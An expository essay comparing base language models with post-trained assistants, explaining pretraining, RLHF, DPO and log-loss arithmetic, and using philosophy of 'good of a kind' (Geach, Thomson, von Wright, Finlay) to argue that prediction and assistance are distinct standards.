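# Base language model or fine-tuned assistant: two standards for judging one network

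## One network, two stages of training and two ways to score it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a *base model*. In post-training, they train the same network further to answer requests helpfully and within set limits, which turns it into an *assistant* such as ChatGPT.

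Post-training makes the network much more useful to most people. In the best-known early result, described by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an assistant with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. Post-training also tends to make the network worse at prediction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared several assistants with their base models and measured larger prediction errors in the assistants. The pattern persists in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predict human responses better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison.

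So the same training improves a network by one measure and damages it by another. How to interpret this depends on the details of both measures.

### From tokens to a base model

A network predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits the phrase "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces and capitals matter, so "red" and " red" may be different tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token in ordinary English is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

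Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and sum to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability might fall on " Paris", a little on " a" or " located", and almost none on any of the thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. (The program can also take the most probable token every time, a setting known as temperature zero.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of its steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

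P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Pretraining fits these probabilities to text. A training program gives the network a passage, checks the probability the network assigned to each actual next token, and changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly to raise those probabilities. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the process in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and they released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished networks. Their larger model, with 32 billion weights, processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. The base model took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model.

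*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical task of recovering a probability distribution from samples of it. The optimal base model is then the one whose probabilities equal those of the training text. Truth matters only indirectly, to the extent that the text is true. Kalai and colleagues point out that a network that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid errors but fail completely at density estimation. Their account clarifies what can be called the *predictor's standard*, by which a network is good to the extent that its probabilities match a given body of text.

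A network that does well by this standard can be awkward to talk to. Lambert describes a base model that responds to the question "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a reasonable guess at how a document that opens with a quiz question might continue. He also gave a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a list of dated news items and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

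### The steps of post-training

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that imitation first teaches form, then preference tuning teaches taste, and finally reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches judgment. Training recipes differ in the order and number of rounds, but most include some version of all three.

*Imitation of good answers*, or supervised fine-tuning, comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the network to predict the answers token by token, using the same loss function as in pretraining. Lambert notes that the training program usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so that the network learns to produce replies rather than questions, and that special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. InstructGPT was trained on about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 on about a million.

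*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the older form of preference tuning. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting too far. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from those at the start, so a smaller β penalises the same movement less.

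*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, the training program compares the network with a frozen copy of its starting point and widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Because only the gap matters, the probabilities of both answers can fall during training, as Lambert explains, provided that the rejected one falls further.

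*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* replaces the reward model with a test that a program can run. In mathematics the test compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on sample inputs. The network produces several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. Türkoğlu reports, for example, that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way with no imitation stage beforehand, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition.

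After the imitation stage, training favors answers that raters prefer or that pass a test. How often an answer appears in a body of text affects training only through the penalty for drifting. Rater preferences and test results are stand-ins for what developers want, the *assistant's standard*, by which a network is good to the extent that its answers serve the people it works for, honestly and without harm.

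The two stages are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material before any post-training, and included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare it for that stage. A base model trained this way already predicts text that partly resembles an assistant's. By Lambert's figures, post-training took only about 5% of the computing behind DeepSeek R1, and its share at the leading laboratories has since grown.

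### Scoring a prediction

An invented example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the source text, followed by answer A in 60% of cases, answer B in 30% and answer C in 10%. Each answer is a single token, to keep the arithmetic short.

*Log loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A prediction made with probability 1 costs nothing if it comes true, one made with probability one half costs 0.69 nats, and one made with probability one in a hundred costs 4.61. A base model that has learnt the frequencies exactly gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its log loss is

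0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of log loss. The base model's perplexity is 2.45. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* options has a perplexity of *k*, so the base model is about as uncertain as if it had two and a half equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures.

The base model cannot reach zero, because the text itself varies. Nor can any other model beat it. Write p for the frequencies in the source and q for the model's probabilities. The average loss then splits into two parts:

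−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The part without q is the entropy, which depends only on the text and is the 0.90 nats just computed. The remainder is the KL divergence of the model from the source, and it is never negative. This is because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. Reversing the sign gives Gibbs' inequality, which states that the divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Average log loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and exaggerating them raises it. For example, a model that moved ten percentage points from B to A would score 0.93.

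Preference tuning works by multiplying probabilities. If tuning in favour of answer A multiplies that answer's probability by *e*⁴ (about 55) and rescales all three probabilities to sum to one, the tuned model gives A about 98.8%, B 0.9% and C 0.3%. On the same source text, its log loss is 2.00 nats and its perplexity is 7.38.

In the 60 cases out of 100 where A comes next, the tuned model is the better predictor by half a nat each time. In the other 40 it is worse by 3.5 nats each time, and these losses outweigh the gains. Overall, it scores worse than a model that gives each of the three possible answers a probability of one third, which would have a perplexity of 3.

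Log loss scores a model's predictions as a whole, and two other measurements pick out particular aspects. *Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions come true. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) defines it for answers as the match between confidence and the observed chance of being correct. To test it, one gathers the predictions that a model made with, say, 70% confidence and checks whether about 70% of them came true. A model can be well calibrated but ignorant, as long as its probabilities reflect its ignorance. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that knows nothing about a language and gives every string the same probability passes their version of the test.

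The example also shows that calibration depends on what is being predicted. If the prediction is "the source text continues with A", the base model is exactly calibrated and the tuned model is overconfident by 39 points. If the prediction is "A is the correct answer", the frequencies in the text are not enough to judge calibration, because a common answer may be wrong. Training on log loss gives some reason to expect calibration on the text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives such a prediction for networks trained with that loss, including those that have gone through imitation training. It finds no grounds to expect the same after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though the theory does not rule it out.

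*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ when it is sampled repeatedly. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as different. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared them in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted or implied one another. They separately measured how much answers to *different* prompts vary, which shows whether a model answers in the same style whatever the request. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) groups answers that have the same meaning and counts the groups. By this count, 16 samples from the base model in the example would contain 2.8 distinct answers on average, and 16 from the tuned model would contain 1.2.

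| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 60%, 30%, 10% | 98.8%, 0.9%, 0.3% |
| Log loss on the source text | 0.90 nats | 2.00 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.45 | 7.38 |
| Chance that two samples differ | 54% | 2.4% |
| Distinct answers in 16 samples | 2.8 | 1.2 |

By the predictor's standard, the base model wins every row that bears on prediction, and no model could do better. But suppose users want answer A. When each model is sampled at its own probabilities, the tuned model gives A about 99 times in 100 and the base model gives it 60 times. The tuned model assigns A a probability of 98.8%, compared with 60% in the text, which makes its log loss much worse but also makes it more dependable for these users. The two standards therefore rank the models in opposite order.

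The example is limited in two ways. At temperature zero both models would answer A every time, so they would differ in log loss but not in practice. The tuned model's advantage also depends on the raters having favoured the right answer. If users want B, the base model gives it 30 times in 100 and the tuned model about once.

### Two questions about "one network"

The phrase "one network" covers two separate matters when we say that one network has become better at one thing and worse at another.

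Both standards can apply to the same set of weights at the same time. In the example, the tuned weights are a poor predictor of the source text but a good assistant for people who want A, while the base weights are an ideal predictor but a mediocre assistant. Each pair of judgments is consistent, and becomes a problem only if someone demands a single overall grade, because log loss measures how well the network predicts a text and usefulness measures how well it serves its users.

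Or someone may compare the weights before and after tuning and ask whether the network got worse. This claim about change needs more support, including a single standard applied to both versions and a reason for choosing that standard over the other. It also assumes that the standard that suited the earlier network still suits the later one. Being able to compute the tuned network's log loss doesn't make log loss a suitable standard, though it makes the assumption easy to accept. Anyone can compute it, because post-training normally leaves the architecture alone and the tuned network still outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. But in reinforcement learning, a network's probabilities form a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. A probability of 98.8% on answer A may then reflect a settled way of replying more than a forecast about documents.

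Tuning doesn't have to destroy anything, because the developer can keep a copy of the earlier weights. Ettinger and colleagues published theirs, so the Olmo 3 base model and the assistants made from it are both available, and a researcher who wants predictions can load the base model. If the network has lost something, then whatever persists from one set of weights to the next must have lost it, and it is not obvious what that is or what it was supposed to be good at.

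Post-training can raise a network's log loss, worsen its calibration and narrow its output while making its answers more useful. This may be a loss if a language model is fundamentally a predictor, or a gain if prediction was only ever a means to useful answers. Or the network may have become a different kind of thing, with its own standard. Choosing among these descriptions is even harder if a language model is a *simulator*, a rule that generates many possible speakers without being any of them, because it is then unclear whether the helpful assistant is the network itself or only one of the characters it can produce.

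## What it is to be good of a kind

Anyone who asks whether post-training made a network better or worse uses a comparative form of "good". Many philosophers hold that "good" has no definite meaning until a noun completes it, so a network can be a good predictor or a good assistant but cannot simply be good. The classic statement of this view is *Good and Evil* (1956), by the British philosopher Peter Geach, and much of the later debate consists of attempts to repair his argument or avoid its conclusion.

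### Geach's argument

Geach calls an adjective A *predicative* if "x is an A B" splits logically into two separate claims, "x is a B" and "x is A", and *attributive* otherwise. "Red" is predicative, because "this is a red book" means that the thing is a book and that it is red. "Big" is attributive. If "this is a big flea" split the same way, a big flea would be big, and since fleas are animals, it would be a big animal.

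Geach argues that "good" works like "big". One observer can see that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with keener sight sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car in this way, with one finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. Even when "good" stands alone, the speaker has some noun in mind. In Geach's words, "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

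*What Is an Attributive Adjective?* points out that Geach never explained what it means for a phrase to split up logically. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a more exact test in *Normativity* (2008), whose first chapter NonZeroSum reproduces in *On Goodness and Normativity (Judith Jarvis Thomson)*. She asks whether an adjective that applies to something as a member of one kind must also apply to it as a member of another. A red car that is also a Mercedes must be a red Mercedes, so "red" is predicative. A good tennis player who also plays chess is not necessarily a good chess player, so "good" is attributive.

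Networks give the same results. If a network is a predictor with 32 billion weights and is also an assistant, then it is an assistant with 32 billion weights. If it is a good predictor and is also an assistant, it may still be a terrible assistant. ("Large" fails the test as well. The 32-billion-weight network is the large one in the Olmo 3 family, but it is small beside Llama 3.1 405B.)

Geach was also arguing against a group of Oxford philosophers who thought that "good" mainly expresses commendation. They reasoned that good knives and good stomachs share no features, so the constant part of the word's meaning could not be a description. Geach replied that "the square of" has a single meaning even though squaring multiplies different numbers by different amounts, doubling 2 and tripling 3. "Good" may likewise have one meaning that picks out different features for different nouns. The word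 also need not express commendation, since a commando leader may want a good burglar for a raid without approving of burglary. On this view, a person who dislikes chatbots can still tell a good assistant from a poor one, and good assistants need not share any feature with good predictors.

### Kinds that fix a standard

To call something good, we have to say what kind of thing it is, and only some kinds supply a standard. Thomson called a kind *goodness-fixing* if what it is to belong to the kind settles what a good member is like. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on Goodness*, gives umbrellas, carving knives and lawnmowers as the simplest cases. An umbrella is a portable cover against rain, so a good one keeps the rain off and is easy to carry. Organs are nearly as simple. A pancreas releases insulin and digestive enzymes, and a good one releases them in the right amounts. Pebbles are not a goodness-fixing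 kind. A pebble is just a small, worn stone, and nothing in that description separates good pebbles from bad ones, though some are good for skimming across a pond.

Lenman warns against confusing a good member of a kind with a good specimen. A lump of quartz can be a good specimen to show a geology class, although there is no such thing as a good lump of quartz. He also doubts that being good of a kind applies as widely as Thomson thought. She held that a good tiger is a physically fit one. Lenman is not sure that tigers have a standard of goodness, as lawnmowers do and pebbles do not, and he sees no reason to praise a healthy smallpox virus.

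The simple cases are simple because the kinds involved have purposes. In the lecture *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says a purpose is essential to a kind when a thing must be able to serve that purpose to belong to the kind. A hammer, for example, must be able to drive in nails. This suggests examining the words people apply to language models by asking what a thing must be able to do to deserve each name.

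The term "neural network" doesn't set a standard for what makes one good. A neural network is an arrangement of simple computing units with adjustable weights on the connections between them, and one with random weights that computes nothing useful is still a neural network. People build networks for purposes ranging from recognising faces to predicting text, but the name doesn't depend on any of them. Geach's example of the hygrometer is different. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't fully know what "hygrometer" means, but can look it up and learn that they measure humidity. Neural networks in general have no such purpose to look up, so the standard for "a good neural network" has to come from the context, as Geach thought it does for "a good thing".

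"Next-token predictor" sets a standard, accuracy, but the standard is incomplete until we specify a body of text, because a network that predicts English novels well may predict computer code badly. Von Wright describes a carving knife that cuts mutton well but not pork. He says we can call it good in one respect and not in another, or we can treat mutton knives and pork knives as separate kinds. The same options apply to predictors. People also use "predictor" more broadly, for anything that outputs a probability for each possible next token, whatever the probabilities are for, and in that sense the word sets no standard because it describes only the format of the output.

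People use the phrase "language model" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the narrow sense, it means a model *of* language, which, like a map, is good to the extent that it accurately represents its subject. This is the same standard that applies to a predictor. In the broad sense, the phrase refers to a type of design. Engineers use it this way when they call a network whose weights are still random an untrained language model, and the public does when it calls ChatGPT a language model without caring how closely it matches any body of text. The accuracy standard comes from the narrow sense, so the fact that ChatGPT is a language model in the broad sense does not show that it is good only if it models language accurately.

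The word "assistant" names a role, and that role sets the standard for judging an assistant. Von Wright distinguishes the goodness of tools from technical goodness, his term for being good at some activity, as a good general is good at what generals do. Assisting people means helping them do what they are trying to do. Something that could not help anybody with anything would not be an assistant, and a good assistant is one that helps people well.

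The word "assistant" less obviously covers honesty and the avoidance of harm. Honesty towards the person being helped is nearly part of helping, since misleading help tends to fail. But helping someone doesn't require avoiding harm to other people, since a burglar can have an excellent assistant. Von Wright notes that in English a deaf watch-dog is a *poor* watch-dog, because it doesn't notice strangers, while one that bites members of the family is a *bad* watch-dog, even if it serves its purpose well. By analogy, an assistant that writes broken code is poor, and one that writes working malware on request is bad. The assistant's standard rules out both, but the word "assistant" alone accounts only for the requirement to help. The rest comes from a fuller description of the kind, such as "assistant for the general public".

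### What settles the standard for an artifact

People can agree on these definitions and still disagree about what a particular artifact is for. They might appeal to its maker's purpose, the selection process that shaped it, or its present use.

A spade is designed for digging, so it is natural to judge it by its maker's purpose. But intending something to be a spade is not enough to make it one. An inventor who intends a sheet of wet paper to be a spade has not made even a bad spade.

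Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. We take pumping to be their function because it helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Trained networks are also products of selection. Pretraining selects for low log loss, so a base model's weights have their final values because those values predicted the text well.

This section uses a formula from Thomson's *Goodness and Advice* (1999). A good fountain pen is one that would serve well the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens. It must not leak, it must hold enough ink for several pages, and its nib must not tear the paper. The word "typical" excludes eccentric uses. A knife with a thick, heavy handle may drive in nails, and von Wright allows that it is then good *as* a hammer. But it is not a good hammer, and driving nails well doesn't make it a good knife.

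The three approaches give the same answer for most tools but can give different answers for base models. In an invented case, a laboratory trains three base models of the same size. Model P has the lowest log loss on a fresh sample of text. Model Q predicts that text slightly less well but becomes the best assistant after post-training. Model R predicts the text worst but best forecasts how people answer survey questions, and after the release most users turn out to be social scientists who want such forecasts. Q is the best base model by the maker's purpose, because the laboratory wanted a starting point for assistants. P is the best by what training selected for, which was low log loss, and R is the best by present use. The laboratory and the social scientists could therefore rank the models differently even if they agreed on every measurement.

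The case combines two real practices. Olmo 3's developers shaped their base model with post-training in mind, and researchers compare base models on how well they predict human responses.

None of the three approaches settles the question alone. Selection explains why the weights have their values, but people set up that selection, and they may have chosen log loss only as a means to something else. Post-training also puts the same weights through further selection by ratings and tests. An assistant's history therefore supports two standards, and the choice between them depends on whether tuning moves a network from one kind to another. The maker's purpose is a weak guide once other people have the artifact and want it for their own reasons. Thomson's formula handles this best, but if developers and social scientists are both typical users, it gives no single ranking of P, Q and R. To get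 one, we have to specify who wants the model and for what.

Once someone states the purpose, the judgment is true or false. Von Wright imagines a man carving meat who wants smooth slices and says that the sharper of two knives is better. This is a claim about how the knife cuts, and the man could be wrong. Von Wright separates two connections in the example. Sharpness causes smooth cutting, though for some materials it might not. Given what the man wants, it follows logically that smooth cutting is better cutting.

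Log loss matters for predictors and assistants in these two ways. For a predictor, low log loss is like smooth cutting, because predicting better means having lower log loss. For an assistant, it is more like sharpness, because its connection to good assistance is causal and can fail. A network that predicts medical text well has probably learned some medicine, which may help it answer medical questions.

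### One thing, two verdicts

A man can be a good cobbler and a bad father. Without the nouns, he would be both good and bad, which sounds like a contradiction. We usually avoid this by adding an "as" phrase, so that he is good as a cobbler and bad as a father. Philosophers often write *qua*, the Latin equivalent, and some have adopted unusual views of individuals, truth or identity to explain how such phrases work. Loets, in *Qua Qualification*, argues that these views are unnecessary because an "as" phrase simply ascribes a relational property to an individual. A woman who is a judge by day and a janitor by night may be careful as a judge and careless as a janitor. The same woman stands in different relations to two jobs, much as a town can be north of Rome and south of Paris.

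The tuned network in the earlier three-answer example is in the same position. It is a poor predictor of the source text and a good assistant for people who want answer A. Both can be true without there being two networks in one set of weights.

"As" phrases are ambiguous in one way. Von Wright observes that "X is good as a K" often implies that X is not a K, whereas "X is as a K good" usually means that X is a K and a good one. A base model given a prompt written as a helpful conversation may answer questions well enough to be good as an assistant, just as the heavy-handled knife is good as a hammer. Calling the model a good assistant also implies that it is an assistant.

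Several tempting inferences fail when the "as" phrases are made explicit:

- The network is a good predictor and it is an assistant, so it is a good assistant.
- The network is a good assistant and it is a predictor, so it is a good predictor.
- Tuning made the network a worse predictor, so tuning made the network worse.
- Each token in the answer is a good prediction, so the answer is good.

The inferences from predictor to assistant and back fail for the same reason as the one about tennis and chess. The inference about tuning drops the noun from its conclusion, so either the conclusion has no standard or the reader supplies "as an assistant", which the premise does not support. Geach gives a parallel for the inference about tokens. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act, since the player may have broken a promise to be somewhere else.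 Similarly, each token in the rambling text that Llama 3.1 405B produced about the president in 2006 may have been a likely continuation, but the whole text was a poor answer.

One cannot average the two verdicts either. Thomson observes that St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and that chocolate is good because it tastes good, but that it makes no sense to ask which was better. Log loss and helpfulness also have no common unit, unless someone has a purpose that determines how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

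Still, being good of one kind can be evidence of being good of another. A cobbler's patience with his work may suggest that he is patient with his children, and one could check by watching him at home. Similarly, a network's skill at prediction may indicate skill at assisting, but only experiments can show how reliable that indication is.

### The Moorean objection

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that ethics rests on a property of goodness that cannot be defined. His defenders hold that some things, perhaps pleasure or knowledge, are simply good. They can accept what Geach and Thomson say about cars and tennis players and deny only that "good" always works this way. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) discusses a standard comparison with "famous". A man can be a famous stamp collector without being famous, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous, so one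 adjective can have both uses. Thomson replied that we know what it is to be simply famous, namely to be well known, and asked what it could be to be simply good. Almotahari and Hosein think this will not persuade her opponents, since Moore thought that goodness had no analysis, and we don't give up on truth or existence because they are hard to analyse.

They offer a different argument for Thomson's conclusion that there is no such property as plain goodness. If there were, we could think about it, and so could express it by saying "X is good". We could then also express it in a phrase such as "X is a good toaster". But nobody can use that phrase to mean that X is a toaster and is also plain good. "Famous" passes this test, since "a famous stamp collector" can mean someone who collects stamps and is also famous. A Moorean could reject the step from "X is good" to "X is a good toaster", but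 would then have to explain why "good" loses its plain meaning when a noun follows it.

In *Simply Good*, Tucker defends Moore while granting that good acts, good dryers and good lessons share no single property of goodness. He argues that Moore never needed one. Moore was mainly concerned with intrinsic goodness, which depends only on a thing's own nature and which the thing would keep if nothing else existed. Similarly, a happy marriage between two good people seems to Lenman to be a good thing, not merely good for the couple. This is a reasonable point about ordinary judgment, and Geach's tests do not refute it.

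The idea of intrinsic goodness would change little in a comparison between a base model and an assistant. Alone in an empty universe, neither set of weights would have any text to predict or anyone to help, so neither is likely to be intrinsically good. A Moorean can, however, rank actions. By the rule that Tucker takes from Moore, an action is right only if no available alternative would have had intrinsically better results. A Moorean could therefore ask whether releasing the base model, the assistant or both would lead to the most knowledge or pleasure. This would give a single ranking without "as" phrases such as "good as an assistant", but it would rank decisions by their results, and a network's log loss would count only through its effects.

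### Good relative to an end

Stephen Finlay, in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), agrees that "good" is incomplete but holds that an end completes it and not a kind. Laskowski (2014), in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat*, explains the theory by comparing "good" with "tall". LeBron James is tall for a basketball player and the philosopher Derek Parfit was tall for a philosopher. "Tall" has the same meaning in both cases, and the context supplies the comparison group. On Finlay's theory the context supplies "good" with an end. Roughly, *p* is good relative to an end *e* when *p* makes *e* more probable:

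P(*e* | *p*) > P(*e* | not *p*)

In Laskowski's example, people at a film studio say it is good that they used the computer with a particular editing program. They mean that using it made them more likely to get the film edited.

In the three-answer example, choosing the tuned network over the base model raises the probability that the user receives answer A from 60% to 98.8%, so the choice is good if that is the goal. If the goal is for the user to receive answer B, the same choice is bad, because it lowers the probability from 30% to 0.9%. If a researcher wants a thousand samples that reflect how the source text varies, the base model is the better choice. We can make these comparisons without deciding whether the tuned network is a predictor, an assistant or both.

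Kinds still matter, because listeners can infer from a noun such as "assistant" which end the speaker has in mind. Thomson allows for goodness that isn't goodness of a kind, such as being good for making cheesecake, good with children or good as Ophelia in *Hamlet*. Her view differs more clearly from Finlay's over cases such as the knife that drives in nails. Using the knife is good relative to that end, but people don't call it a good hammer. A defender of Finlay can answer that "hammer" also requires a certain shape, but that brings back a condition on kinds that the end alone doesn't provide.

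Finlay holds that context normally supplies an end that the speaker or the audience wants. Laskowski's own objection is that an end might instead come up in conversation because it is important, in a sense of "important" that the theory has not reduced to anything else. Applied to networks, Finlay's account replaces the question of whether tuning made a network better with a separate question for each end, many of which can be answered by measurement. But it does not determine which ends matter most. A company that sells an assistant and a psychologist who forecasts survey answers can both be right when they call different networks "better", and they would need some other argument to decide which end should guide development.

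## How preference tuning makes a network worse at predicting text

In the three-answer example, tuning multiplied the odds in favour of answer A by *e*⁴, from 1.5:1 to about 82:1, and raised the network's perplexity on the source text from 2.45 to 7.38. The multiplier follows from the objective that developers normally use in preference tuning, given one particular reward and one strength of penalty. The algebra behind it explains why a network that pleases its raters tends to predict text less well.

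### The penalised objective

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y, q(y) the probability that the tuned model gives to it, and r(y) the reward for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the usual aim as finding the q that maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

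The first sum is the expected reward, the average score of the tuned model's answers. The second is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model. Its logarithm is positive for answers that tuning has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable, and the sum averages it over the tuned model's answers. A change that adds one nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than β. In practice p often comes from the network after the imitation stage rather than the base model, but the mathematics is the same.

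Without the penalty, the best q puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer. They call this distribution collapse.

With the penalty, the best q is

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all the answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with calculus, and the idea is simple. Suppose training moves a little probability from one answer to another. The move raises J if the receiving answer has the higher value of r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)), which is its reward minus a charge for how far its probability has already risen. At the maximum no such move can help, so this quantity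 must be the same for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives the formula.

An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that no other distribution does as well:

J(q) = β ln Z − β × (the KL divergence of q from q*)

To check it, substitute ln q* = ln p + r/β − ln Z into the divergence. Only the last term depends on q. By Gibbs' inequality it is zero when q equals q*, and otherwise it lowers the total. (Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian conditioning, with the base model as the prior.)

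In the example, answer A has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If β is 1, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, while B and C keep 0.3 and 0.1. The total is 2.03, so A's probability is 1.63/2.03, or about 80%. If β is 0.25, the multiplier is *e*⁴ and A's probability is 98.8%. B remains three times as probable as C in both cases because they have the same reward.

| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | Only A |
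|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 60%, 30%, 10% | 80.3%, 14.8%, 4.9% | 98.8%, 0.9%, 0.3% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Divergence in the penalty | 0 | 0.09 nats | 0.45 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Rise in log loss on the source text | 0 | 0.11 nats | 1.10 nats | infinite |
| Perplexity on the source text | 2.45 | 2.74 | 7.38 | infinite |

### Why the penalty does not protect prediction

The base model in the example matches the source text exactly, so any change to its probabilities raises log loss. At the optimum, the rise is ln Z minus the base model's average reward divided by β. For β = 0.25, that is 3.50 − 2.40 = 1.10 nats. The rise is zero only when every answer the base model might give earns the same reward. Whether the raters' preferences are wise doesn't affect this result, since a wise preference and a foolish one of equal strength for the same answer change the probabilities in the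 same way.

Real base models predict text imperfectly, so tuning on the right reward could improve their predictions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward that is positive for outputs to which the starting model assigns too little probability and negative for outputs to which it assigns too much. Tuning on this reward recovers the true distribution exactly. But developers ask raters which answer is better, and the base model has not necessarily underestimated how often the better answer occurs.

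The penalty is meant to keep the tuned model near the base model, but it can leave much of the damage in place because it averages over the tuned model's answers, while log loss averages over the source text. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty therefore discourages a network from producing text that is unlikely under the base model, but not from neglecting text that is likely under it. In the table, a network that always gives answer A is penalized for just 0.51 nats of divergence, but its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to answers that make up 40% of the text.

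At β = 0.25, that collapsed network scores 0.872 on the objective and the optimum scores 0.875, a difference so small that an actual training run may not settle on the better one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines networks that cannot represent the optimum exactly. It predicts qualitatively that if β is small enough, any advantage in the share of answers that pass the test outweighs closeness to the base model, so training drifts towards collapsed networks. This prediction implies that the formula can understate the loss.

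### Llama 2 and OLMo

In 2024, Li and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of how preference tuning affects text prediction. They started from two families of base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. They examined Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, which are both tuned from Llama 2, and a version of OLMo tuned with RLHF.

Researchers measured the perplexity of base models and their tuned versions on nine collections of text. Wikipedia, a large web crawl and a set of scientific papers represented ordinary pretraining text. BBC news stories and scientific papers from after the models' development provided new material. The other four collections were closer to an assistant's work. One contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with assistants, including the dialogues that Anthropic gathered to train helpful and harmless models. The tuned models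 had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations.

Preference tuning makes a network worse at predicting even conversations between users and assistants. It raises the probability of the replies that raters want *this* network to give, which can differ from the replies that another assistant gave in a transcript. The transcript also contains the users' messages, which preference tuning doesn't train the network to produce.

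Overconfidence could have caused the higher perplexity without changing how the network ranks tokens. To test this, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 predict the last word of narrative passages and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. This count ignores the size of the probabilities. The base model with 7 billion weights predicted the word correctly 68.4% of the time and ranked an average of 7.6 wrong tokens above the right one. Its tuned version scored 56.7% and 10.0. For the pair with 70 billion weights, accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 66.5%, though the average count rose from 6.2 to 8.6. Tuning had therefore changed the ranking as well, but in the larger model it had little effect on how often the top-ranked token was right.

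The tuned models were much better at predicting their own writing. When they continued text they had generated, they gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, the tuned models were if anything slightly less certain than the base models, giving a non-negligible probability to a few more tokens.

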